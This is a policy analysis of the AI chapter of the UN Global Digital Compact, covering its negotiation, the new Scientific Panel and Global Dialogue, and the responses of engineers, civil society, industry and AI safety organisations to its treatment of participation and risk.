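# How civil society, industry and AI safety groups responded to the AI provisions of the UN Global Digital Compact

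## What the Compact says about AI and how it was negotiated

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration that also covers development, peace and security, and the reform of global institutions. The first four of the Compact's five objectives cover internet access, the digital economy, human rights online and data governance, and Objective 5 covers artificial intelligence. Digital rights groups, internet engineers, technology companies and AI safety organisations have argued over who helped shape Objective 5, which risks it should name, and whether it should have prohibited any uses of AI.

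UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the summit that states had reached the first "truly universal agreement" on AI governance, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summit of the Future* (2024). The General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI, in March and July 2024. The Compact mainly added a commitment to create two UN bodies, a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue.

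### Legal status and scope

States adopted the Compact as part of a General Assembly resolution. They did not ratify it as they would a treaty, and they set up no court or committee to enforce it. In a 2025 policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, Aishwarya Narayanan describes the Pact and its annexes as at best a reflection of what states aspire to. Governments also kept wide latitude over implementation, promising to carry it out while "respecting national policies and priorities and applicable legal frameworks". A government that does nothing breaks no law, though it may face diplomatic consequences. Even those are uncertain. Narayanan notes that within months of the Compact's adoption, states negotiating other UN resolutions were uneasy about repeating its language.

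The agreement applies only "in the non-military domain", so it does not cover autonomous weapons or other military AI. The General Assembly repeated this exclusion when it set up the Panel and the Dialogue.

Only states can adopt a General Assembly text, but they invited companies, universities, civil society groups and the technical community (the engineers and organisations that run the internet's standards, names and addresses) to endorse the Compact voluntarily and help carry it out. By the end of 2024 it had 315 endorsements from organisations in 93 countries. Governments had already fixed the wording, so endorsement carried no vote on it.

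### What Objective 5 commits states to

In other chapters, governments accepted some numerical targets, such as connecting the remaining 2.6 billion people to the internet, and set a 2030 deadline for many of them. Objective 5 has no numerical target and no 2030 deadline. Its firmest commitments are collective, and states could meet them by voting together in the General Assembly.

States first committed to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "within the United Nations", with balanced geographic representation, to assess the technology's impacts, risks and opportunities. The UN General Assembly set out the details a year later in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may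 share a nationality or affiliation. They synthesise existing research in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". States were obliged to create the Panel, but they need not give it information about AI systems under development in their territory or act on its findings.

The second commitment was to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other stakeholders held alongside existing UN conferences. Under the 2025 resolution, it meets once a year for up to two days. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as a non-negotiating format for comparing practice rather than drafting treaties. They add that the UN gave it no new money from its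 regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and the existing resources of UN organisations. States may choose whether to attend and are not bound by anything discussed there.

Much of the rest of the chapter deals with capacity-building, meaning help for developing countries "to access, develop, use and govern" AI. This is meant to address the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build and use AI and those that cannot. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies, according to which American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that organisations around the world use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have no such centres. In response, states agreed to encourage training programmes and partnerships, wider access to open models and data, and affordable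 computing power, but no state committed to giving any particular country a specific amount of help.

In the Compact, governments called on standards organisations to collaborate on interoperable AI standards, which allow systems built in different places to work together, and to uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights in that work. Governments did not commit to making these standards compulsory.

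The financing clause is weaker still, because it obliges states only to consider funding options. States asked Secretary-General Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for capacity-building and submit them to the General Assembly by September 2025. He was to take into account a proposal for a Global Fund on AI from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group he had convened in 2023.

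The closest thing to a rule about AI systems themselves is a promise to "promote transparency, accountability and robust human oversight". States did not define robust oversight, list the systems that need it, or name an authority to check for it. They also did not mention the dangers specific to the most capable models. Objective 5 places no duties on developers, but in Objective 3, the human rights chapter, states asked technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence and take measures such as labelling AI-generated material.

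### From written submissions to adoption

Guterres proposed a digital compact in 2021. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, an online record of the process, traces the steps that followed. In October 2022, Rwanda and Sweden became co-facilitators, whose UN ambassadors were to chair the talks and draft the text. Anyone could send the UN written submissions until 30 April 2023, and that spring the co-facilitators held eight thematic sessions, including one on AI and other emerging technologies. Zambia replaced Rwanda in October 2023, so Sweden and Zambia led the work on the text. They consulted states on 29 February 2024 and other stakeholders the next day, then published a first draft on 1 April. The draft already included a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI.

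Revised drafts followed on 15 May and 26 June, according to EuroDIG's *Digital Cooperation*. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) contains the May version, and the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is the June version. Comparing both with the final text shows how the AI chapter changed in four months.

| Provision | Draft of 15 May | Draft of 26 June | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
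| Scientific body | Panel on AI and emerging technologies, which would also help develop common definitions and mitigation measures | Panel on AI alone, with annual reports | Independent panel on AI alone, with no reporting schedule |
| Policy forum | Yearly contact group of government AI experts | Annual dialogue of member states, informed by stakeholders' input | Dialogue of governments and all relevant stakeholders, with no set frequency |
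| Common rules | Interoperable norms, safety standards and risk management | Same | Compatible approaches, through shared best practices and common understanding |
| Money | Global fund, to open in 2025 with 100 million dollars in voluntary contributions | Global fund, with no sum named | Request for voluntary financing options |

The negotiations weakened some AI provisions and strengthened others. The fund was dropped, as was the reference to safety standards and risk management in the passage on common rules. But the pledge on transparency, accountability and human oversight, which was missing from the May draft's list of AI aims, was added in June, and the final version of the Dialogue is open to more participants than either draft had proposed.

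Governments negotiated the last versions behind closed doors, while the co-facilitators briefed civil society groups, some of which later complained that they had little influence. The talks continued into the days before the summit. At that stage UN negotiators commonly use a silence procedure, in which the chairs circulate a text that counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. According to the South Centre brief, at least one state objected to the Compact's final draft during this procedure. The President of the General Assembly presented the finished texts only on the eve of the summit. Russia then proposed an amendment to the Pact. Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to seven. Immediately afterwards, member states adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus.

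### Multilateral and multistakeholder

Much of the argument over the Compact was about the difference between "multilateral" and "multistakeholder" processes. In a multilateral process governments negotiate and decide, though they may consult others, while in a multistakeholder process companies, civil society, engineers and academics take part alongside them. The June draft described the Dialogue as a multilateral forum that "brings together Member States" and takes input from other stakeholders. The adopted text describes a multistakeholder meeting "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders".

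The South Centre brief reports that developed countries pressed for the multistakeholder model during the talks and resisted creating new UN mechanisms. Developing countries wanted a multilateral system with the UN at its centre. The final wording on the Dialogue partly met both positions, since the forum sits within the UN but is open to everyone.

According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), the consultations before the Dialogue's first session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. These submissions are not a representative sample of opinion, but the split suggests that a forum of governments alone would have set a different agenda.

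Governments still kept control of the decisions. The Compact left the design of both new bodies to "an intergovernmental process and consultations with other relevant stakeholders". The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) lists separate consultations with member states, on 17 January and 19 February 2025, and with stakeholders, on 18 February.

### The two bodies and the coming review

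Costa Rica and Spain led those talks, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Panel's 40 members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026), and its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries, and will meet next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The ambassadors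 of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea will chair that session. Their task is harder than that of the first session's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, because the resolution also requires them to hold intergovernmental consultations and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. After Geneva, the Dialogue's first co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

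Those understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Compact. The best available date for the review is September 2027, given by the Center on International Cooperation. This matches the Compact, in which states scheduled the review for the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens that month. Tanner and colleagues instead have the review coinciding with the New York session in May 2027. The Assembly will then still be in its 81st session, which is set aside for deciding how the review will work, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*. May also fits poorly with resolution 79/325, which requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to finish their consultations in time to inform the review.

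The review has been postponed before. The first draft of the Compact scheduled it every two years from the 80th session, and the May 2024 draft scheduled it for the 81st. At the review, governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Panel's members have three-year terms, but the Assembly has set venues for the Dialogue only for 2026 and 2027.

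## Who had a say in the Compact

People outside government answered consultations and spoke at public events, but only governments decided on the Compact's text. Critics and defenders used "participation" for all of these activities, which is partly why some described the Compact as unusually open and others complained that nobody had listened.

In Objective 5 of the Compact, states called for the "full and equal representation of all countries" but only the "meaningful participation" of stakeholders. They made the same distinction when they left the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to "an intergovernmental process" with consultations alongside it. By 24 June 2025, member states were negotiating a third revision of the draft resolution setting those terms, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

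### The objections of engineers and digital rights groups

On 1 July 2024, nearly 40 internet engineers and other technologists signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024), addressed to Guterres and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. The signatories included Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. All signed in a personal capacity.

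The signatories began by arguing that the internet consists of many independent networks and has no centre of control. Its technical standards come from voluntary bodies that work by consensus, chiefly the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium. The signatories accepted that governments had to deal with online abuse, but they saw a growing willingness to impose a hierarchy on technical matters. They thought some proposals for the Compact showed the same tendency, and they feared damage to the internet and the world's economies. They also objected that states were writing the Compact among themselves and that, beyond some high-level consultations, engineers and others outside government had had "only weak ways to participate".

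The signatories did not say which proposals worried them, so their charge of centralisation is hard to check. Their complaint about participation is easier to check because other groups soon added details.

On 7 August, 19 organisations issued a joint statement as the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism. Most of them run internet domains, such as .uk, .de and .org. The coalition's members had contributed regularly to the consultations but could not tell how their comments had affected the first draft or any revision. The UN had not yet published the latest draft or a timetable for the remaining talks. The coalition also complained that the format and timing of recent consultations had not suited participants around the world. The next consultation began at 14:00 UTC on 22 August, which was 2 a.m. in New Zealand, where one member is based. The coalition repeated its concerns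 there in its *Statement at stakeholder consultation on Revision 3 of Global Digital Compact* (2024).

The coalition defined multistakeholder internet governance as a system in which governments and everyone else take part in policy decisions "on equal footing", so better consultations alone would not have met its standard. Its members also wanted states to scale back the new UN-led initiatives in the Compact and strengthen existing forums.

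After the Compact was adopted, 22 digital rights and other civil society organisations and two individuals issued a joint statement, which the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 published as *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*. They welcomed the Compact and its recognition of the multistakeholder model. But they said they had spent "countless hours" over two years trying to inform a process that lacked transparency and did not engage meaningfully with their submissions. They directed this criticism at both the technology envoy's office and the negotiations. They added that endorsing the Compact or helping to carry it out did not mean approving of how states had made it. The Compact's 315 endorsements are therefore poor evidence that outsiders were satisfied with the process.

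Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, described similar obstacles in *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*. Gaballa (2024) wrote that people outside government could not easily obtain the successive drafts or attend many of the informal discussions.

### Which objections apply to AI

Cerf and the other signatories did not mention AI, and neither did the technical coalition in its August statement. Their argument from the internet's design does not transfer well to AI. The internet works because thousands of independent networks follow common standards, whereas a few companies train the most capable AI models and decide who may use them. States also treated the two subjects differently in the Compact. They wrote that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". For AI they also favoured a multistakeholder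 approach, but gave the UN "an important role" in shaping it.

The objection to new UN bodies applies only partly to AI, though the Panel and the Dialogue were presumably among the initiatives that the coalition wanted to scale back. For internet policy, the coalition could point to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an existing yearly UN meeting open to every country and to anyone else interested in the internet. Much of the intergovernmental work on AI, by contrast, took place in smaller groups, such as the G7 and the OECD. Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the High-level Advisory Body, argued in September 2024 that such efforts were valuable but usually left out many countries, especially in the global South.

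The complaint that comments disappeared applies equally to the AI paragraphs. The same negotiators followed the same procedure for all five of the Compact's objectives, so organisations that commented on AI could trace what happened to their comments no more easily than those that commented on internet governance.

### The case for a stronger role for governments

On 15 August 2024 the Global Digital Justice Forum, a group of civil society organisations that speaks for movements in the global South, answered the open letter. Its members thought fear of a government takeover might be "both misplaced and alarmist". Under the latest draft, governments were to work with companies, civil society and engineers. Its proposals on the internet, data and AI were in line with the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN summit of 2003 and 2005 that led to the creation of the IGF.

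The Forum mainly argued that only governments can take on certain duties. Its members wrote that markets had left half the world offline and that people needed states to guarantee their right to take part in the digital economy. The Compact's own figure is closer to a third, though the argument does not depend on the exact share. They also disputed the engineers' picture of the internet as bottom-up and inclusive, arguing that a few large platforms had already centralised it and that keeping governments at a distance would leave those companies in charge. The Forum wanted states to fund public digital infrastructure and to move towards "accountable global data and AI governance architectures".

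Several members developed the case in the online magazine Bot Populi (2024). Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, argued that "laissez-faire multistakeholderism" had allowed large technology companies to capture the places where rules are made. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa thought equal treatment works reasonably well in mature and more equal societies, but that regulators elsewhere must actively favour local firms and researchers whom earlier policy had marginalised. Roberto Bissio of Social Watch asked that technology companies have at least the same responsibilities as confectioners, noting that the United States bans chocolate eggs with toys inside because they could harm children.

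This argument is stronger for AI than for the technical running of the internet. Even when a company that trains AI models and a charity that studies their effects have equal standing in a meeting, the company has more staff to send and knows far more about the models. A government can at least compel the company to disclose information.

Governments do not reliably represent their citizens either, and some that negotiated the Compact cut off internet access at home. Nnenna Nwakanma, a digital policy specialist from Nigeria, told officials in New York on the eve of adoption that some of them would go home and "disrupt internet connectivity". The Forum's members also "would have liked to see much deeper consultation". They agreed with the engineers that there had been too little consultation, but disagreed with them about whether anyone besides governments should share in the decisions.

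On 19 August Cerf wrote to the co-facilitators with Carol Roach, who chaired the advisory group that plans the IGF's meetings. Bot Populi overstated the change since July when it presented this letter as Cerf "backtracking". Cerf had signed the July letter as an individual, but he and Roach were writing for the Internet Governance Forum (2024), and the advisory group's minutes call their letter an IGF communiqué. They did not mention the Global Digital Justice Forum. They found "much to support" in the new draft, especially its recognition of the IGF as the main multistakeholder platform for internet governance. But they objected to four paragraphs that they thought could create a parallel set of UN digital processes with no link to WSIS, which was close to the July complaint about centralisation.

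Three days later, Cerf (2024) offered to have the IGF track how well the Compact was being carried out. States moved partway towards this position in the adopted text, where they promised to build on the IGF when implementing the Compact, but they still created the Global Dialogue as a separate meeting on AI.

### The Action Days

The UN held the Action Days at its New York headquarters on 20 and 21 September to create "additional opportunities for the engagement of all actors", in the words of its *Summit of the Future Action Days* (2024). More than 7,000 people came, compared with about 4,000 at the summit itself, according to UNSDG's *Pact of the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*.

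On the afternoon before world leaders adopted the Compact, the moderator Redi Thlabi invited the audience to submit comments on an online platform. It would open the next day, after the adoption, so their comments would come too late to influence the text. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024).

Rumman Chowdhury, who summarised the digital sessions at the closing ceremony, reported that the event had raised $1.05 billion in pledges for digital inclusion through a platform called Partner to Connect, according to Digital Watch's *Saturday Closing Ceremony* (2024). Chowdhury did not say who had made the pledges or how much was for AI.

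Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave one of the keynote speeches. He spent much of it on the benefits of AI, including translation into more languages, scientific research, flood warnings and economic growth. He acknowledged the problems of inaccuracy, bias, deepfakes and effects on work, and said he also worried that the digital divide could become an AI divide. To help prevent this, he announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training. He asked governments for "smart product regulation" that would reduce harms while resisting "national protectionist impulses", and for frameworks, such as the Compact, that give priority to adopting AI.

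Google's $120 million fund was larger than the $100 million once proposed for the UN fund that states dropped from the Compact. Google could start its fund without anyone's agreement and decide what to teach. In *Google at the 79th United Nations General Assembly*, Karan Bhatia (2024) explained that non-profits would provide the training in local languages, using basic courses designed by Google and others.

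James Manyika spoke later that afternoon, both as a senior vice president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and as the other co-chair of the High-level Advisory Body. He argued that AI governance had to be multistakeholder because governments, companies, researchers and civil society were already pursuing AI's opportunities and dealing with its risks. He added that poorer communities needed help where serving them would not be profitable. Since private laboratories led much of the basic research, he said, companies had a "profound responsibility" to be transparent and to work with everyone the technology affected. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission, put more weight on legislation, saying that "enforcement is everything".

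The ITU's (2024) official list of speakers for the digital sessions on 21 September includes three executives from Google or Alphabet and two from Microsoft, one of them its president, Brad Smith. Amazon, Alibaba Cloud, ZTE, the African mobile operator Vodacom and the mobile industry association GSMA also had speakers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not. The list includes none of the 22 organisations behind the joint civil society statement and nobody who had signed the open letter. Some of them may have spoken at side events, which the list does not cover.

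Civil society had a few speakers, including Nwakanma, who viewed the negotiations more favorably than the joint statement's signatories did. "The success is in the process," Nwakanma said, "and that process is multi-stakeholder."

### What companies and business associations wanted

The business statements on Objective 5 were brief and dealt more with who should take part than with rules for AI. In May 2024 the US Council for International Business (USCIB) raised concerns about new draft language on data governance and AI, but it did not explain them in its short account of the meeting.

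In August 2024, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, asked states to avoid new bodies that might duplicate existing work (Delsol, 2024, *CCIA Remarks on the Global Digital Compact*). If states did create the Panel and the Dialogue, CCIA wanted them to define how both would fit with existing processes and to commit to "meaningful participation from stakeholders". It also asked what a company would be agreeing to by endorsing the Compact. On the day the Compact was adopted, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned that without more inclusive implementation the Dialogue risked "sidelining non-governmental stakeholders" (CCIA, 2024).

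Microsoft had fewer complaints. In *Microsoft at the 79th session of United Nations General Assembly*, Chris Sharrock (2024), its vice president for UN affairs, supported a shared scientific understanding of AI, compatible rules and wider access, all of which were already in Objective 5. He also wrote that Microsoft was the only private company to have contributed at every opportunity open to stakeholders. Euronews (2024) quoted one defence of the process, that it had involved 18 months of consultations with thousands of stakeholders and that large technology companies had played an active part. Sharrock's claim fits that defence, but it also suggests that few organisations had the staff to take part every time.

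The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) made much more detailed comments in 2025, on the first draft of the resolution setting up the two bodies. It wanted the Panel to summarise existing research rather than do its own, and to include experts from the private sector, where much of the knowledge about AI lies (ICC, 2025). It preferred a Dialogue with no binding outcomes, so that participants could compare experience without arguing over the wording of a text. It also objected to calling the Dialogue an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform", because this could suggest separate discussions for governments and for everyone else. States did limit the Panel to existing research, and they did not ask the first Dialogue to negotiate a text. But governments had their own reasons to want weak bodies, so these results do not prove that ICC influenced them.

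The business associations asked for much the same things on participation and duplication as the engineers and the digital rights groups did. This gives some support to the Global Digital Justice Forum's suspicion that an open process suits large companies. By the first Dialogue, business was also asking for specific policies. ICC's *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026) urged governments to invest in energy, networks and data centres, and to keep AI rules "risk-based, proportionate, technology-neutral". It also proposed dividing liability among the companies that build and deploy a system, according to how well each can reduce the risk.

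### Civil society at the first Global Dialogue

The Geneva session in July 2026 was the first large test of whether the UN would include outsiders more fully. Gill, to whom the engineers had addressed their letter two years earlier, said there that AI was too consequential to be shaped by a few (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026).

Five civil society coalitions assessed the session at the end of the month in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called it an important start and praised the co-chairs for trying to bring in a range of participants. But they said that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that opportunities for governments to talk directly with other participants "remained limited". The Global Digital Justice Forum, one of the five, had defended the Compact in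 2024, so this criticism did not come only from groups that distrust a strong role for states.

Many of the coalitions' nine procedural recommendations concern practical obstacles. They asked the UN to help participants get visas, especially those from the global South. They wanted organisers to tell speakers clearly when they are on the list, and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks in advance. They asked for another way to contribute for people who cannot attend, or who attend but never get the floor. They wanted civil society to have a fair share of the plenary speaking places that go to developing countries.

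Civil society had better access to the stage than at the Action Days. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, one of the organisations behind the 2024 joint statement, gave a keynote in the session's high-level governmental segment. The association published it as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The coalitions also approved of the online and regional consultations held beforehand and asked the UN to continue them.

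Groups outside government gained no share in decisions. This mattered little in Geneva, where governments were not negotiating a text, but it will matter more in 2027, when the co-chairs must seek common understandings among governments. The five coalitions asked the new co-chairs to attend the IGF before then and use it to help set the agenda. They did not ask for the equal footing in decisions that the engineers had claimed in running the internet.

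## Which AI risks the Compact names and which it leaves out

Digital rights groups, campaigners from the global South and AI safety organisations wanted the Compact to deal with different dangers. Digital rights groups worried most about surveillance and other human rights violations, while many Southern groups feared the market power of a few technology companies. AI safety organisations are especially concerned with frontier risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. States included a whole chapter on human rights and one principle on market power, but did not mention frontier risk.

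### The wording on risk

Objective 5 of the Compact begins with the need for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to governing AI. In regulation, "risk-based" usually means that developers have more duties when their systems are more dangerous. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts uses of AI into levels of risk and prohibits those at the top level. The Compact sets no risk levels and does not specify which systems are more dangerous, so the phrase commits states to very little.

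The Compact does not define "safe, secure and trustworthy" either, although it uses the phrase repeatedly. Objective 5 contains only one commitment to promote such AI systems, in a paragraph about protecting linguistic and cultural diversity.

The Compact's broadest language on risk is in the introduction, where states recognised that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". The United Nations draft of 26 June 2024 already had this wording, which could equally cover a loss of control over AI or an unforeseen effect of social media. Objective 5 names a narrower set of risks that states "urgently need" to assess, namely those to sustainable development and to the well-being and rights of individuals.

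States were more specific about harms that people already experience. They mentioned AI's possible effects on jobs and the environment, the use of personal data in AI systems, and AI-generated hate speech and discrimination. They also promised effective human oversight throughout a technology's life cycle, which they defined to include evaluation and testing. This is the closest the Compact comes to addressing safety testing of AI models. The Compact does not mention catastrophic or existential risk, loss of control, or frontier or foundation models.

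Governments used stronger language in the main agreement. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) opens by warning of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but states did not link these to AI, and the only existential threat they identified was nuclear war. Their AI commitments in the main Pact concern autonomous weapons and other military uses. They also promised to prepare better for biological risks, including deliberate releases, and asked the Secretary-General to consider how the UN should respond to "complex global shocks" that severely harm much of the world. Both passages would cover a pandemic engineered with the help of AI, but neither mentions AI.

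The Declaration on Future Generations, the Pact's other annex, was another natural place to address long-term risks. States pledged there to mitigate the risks of new technologies in general. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a brief by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo for the Washington think tank Stimson Center, points out that nobody had yet tried to reconcile the two annexes. It proposes a Global AI Foresight Network to connect international organisations' thinking on AI with their thinking on future generations.

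### What digital rights groups found missing

The joint statement published by ARTICLE 19 welcomed the promise to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies. But it objected that states had not committed to "refrain from or cease" using technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights. For AI, such a commitment would mean abandoning any system that no one could operate lawfully, rather than adding safeguards to it. According to the statement, the General Assembly had already set out this commitment in a recent resolution, so the signatories were asking states to repeat it.

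The signatories also found the language on surveillance and encryption vague. States had promised only that their laws in these areas would comply with international law. The signatories wanted states to avoid interfering with people's rights and to refer specifically to their obligations under human rights law. A government can easily assert that a law allowing mass facial recognition, for example, is compliant, but human rights law also requires it to show that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate.

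The signatories thought states could have been firmer about holding large technology companies accountable. In the Compact, states "call on" companies to respect human rights, prevent abuses and provide remedies. They also ask companies to develop accountability frameworks that include "auditable public reports". The states named no auditor and set no penalty for companies that refuse. The signatories concluded that the Compact did not advance norms and that some readers might even think it weakens existing ones.

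Their criticism that the Compact leaves out the damage technology does to the environment goes too far. States' promises on this are thin, but they did agree to minimise the damage, and in Objective 5 they mentioned efforts to address the environmental effects of emerging technologies.

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, signed the joint statement and also published its own assessments. In *UN Global Digital Compact*, its assessment of a late draft, Access Now accepted that an agreement on so many topics would lack depth, but regretted that states were mostly restating baseline standards. It had campaigned since 2018 for enforceable legal instruments on AI instead of "toothless" ethics guidelines, so a non-binding agreement would have disappointed it whatever risks states had listed.

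Its general counsel, Peter Micek, was more positive after states adopted the Compact. In *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*, an interview with the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, he called the emphasis on human rights "a major victory". He also praised the text for mentioning the need for strong encryption, although states referred to encryption only in the clause about complying with international law. The gaps he listed included cybersecurity, which negotiators had removed at the last minute, and the accountability of large companies. He also said that states had not recognised gender-based violence through technology as a critical risk, although they had in fact promised to counter it urgently. Neither Micek nor the joint statement's signatories raised frontier risk.

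### Market power

In April 2024, the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital complained that the first draft did not mention the concentration of power or market dominance. It argued in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) that dominant companies can harm human rights by leaving people fewer ways to find information and express themselves. States later added a principle that fair access to the digital economy depends on "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". This is one of the clearest cases of the final text including something a civil society group had asked for, though others may have asked for it too.

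States did not turn the principle into a specific commitment. The closest commitment is to foster an environment in which smaller businesses can compete. It does not oblige any government to restrain a dominant company.

Contributors to Bot Populi criticised the fourth revision shortly before the Compact was adopted. They argued that training AI models requires so much computing power, data and specialised staff that only the largest companies can afford all three. Those companies then steer research towards methods that suit their resources. Their example was a translation model from Meta that covered 200 languages, 54 of them African. For several of these, including Amharic and two dialects of Twi, small local organisations had better products, but Meta's announcement still drew investment away from local businesses.

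They also described workers in India, Kenya, the Philippines and Mexico who label data and moderate content for AI companies without a guaranteed minimum wage. They wanted explicit commitments on labour and environmental rights along the whole supply chain, and public funding for computing power, perhaps from a tax on large platforms. They also suggested an international research institution, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, to develop AI models for public benefit. States left the tax and the institution out of the Compact. On labour, the Compact covers only efforts to address the "potential negative impacts" of technology on employment, not the conditions of people who already work for the industry.

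The Meta case is good evidence that a dominant company can crowd out better local products. It does not establish that market power is a greater danger than the other risks, which depends on how heavily one weighs present harms against possible future ones. But concern about market power had much more political support than concern about frontier risk. The law and policy site Just Security reported that, during the General Assembly's debate that week, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil criticised an "oligopoly of knowledge" and President Lazarus Chakwera of Malawi said that AI was giving some nations unfair advantages.

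### What AI safety organisations asked for

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, sent the UN its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact*. The institute asked governments and companies to put resources into AI safety research ahead of rapid, uncontrolled deployment, and to spread the funding around the world. It also called for every organisation that builds or uses AI to have a system for managing risks. It suggested that AI laboratories set up whistleblower programmes and secure their systems against leaks, much as biological laboratories follow graded safety levels.

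The institute also proposed a UN forum where every country could discuss any aspect of AI, and an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. It suggested that if the panel improved coordination, the UN could later design an agency with a mission like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The institute described the harms of AI largely as obstacles to the UN's development goals.

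A month later the Future of Life Institute published *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023), based on a consultation with 41 people from 25 organisations, including DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The participants supported a body like the IPCC, a database of AI accidents and independent inspection of advanced systems before release. The idea of an IAEA for AI appears only in a footnote. Participants could contribute anonymously and the institute condensed their answers, so the results do not show what each organisation supported.

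The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, was more direct about frontier risk. Its paper *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* deals with the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The institute explained that developers increase these models' abilities by adding computing power, but cannot predict which abilities will emerge or see how a model reaches its conclusions. They also cannot reliably make a model act according to human values, which researchers call the alignment problem. The institute warned that AI could undermine human control over critical infrastructure if companies keep scaling up such models.

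The institute treated this as compatible with the digital rights agenda. It argued that bias, surveillance, misinformation and loss of control all stem partly from the same two problems: developers are not accountable enough, and nobody can properly inspect how the models work. It therefore proposed remedies that would serve both camps, including independent audits of advanced systems and an international forum to coordinate the auditors. The forum would be modelled on the IAEA's Regulatory Cooperation Forum, where national regulators work together, rather than on the agency's inspections. It also asked for countries and companies to share information about AI incidents, for whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced AI, and for compatible safety standards.

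The table compares the main requests of both institutes with the adopted Compact.

| Request | Nearest provision in the Compact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel like the IPCC | Scientific Panel | Adopted |
| Forum on AI open to all countries | Global Dialogue | Adopted, but without military AI |
| Compatible safety standards | Call on standards organisations to uphold safety, among other aims | Adopted as a request |
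| Scholarships for experts from poorer countries and forecasting staff for the UN | General support for training and partnerships | Diluted |
| Risk management by every AI developer | Request that companies assess their effects on human rights | Diluted |
| Independent audits of advanced models | "Auditable public reports" from companies and audits of data for bias | Absent |
| Sharing of AI incidents | None | Absent |
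| Whistleblower programmes or rights | None | Absent |
| More funding for safety research | None | Absent |
| Agency like the IAEA, as a later step | None | Absent |

States accepted the proposals for studying and discussing AI, but left out those that would have revealed what happens inside AI companies and the one that would have directed money to safety research. The Future of Life Institute also wanted the panel to make recommendations, which the General Assembly later ruled out. The adopted items are weak evidence that the institutes had influence, since the UN's own High-level Advisory Body had proposed a similar panel.

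### Was the omission a failure?

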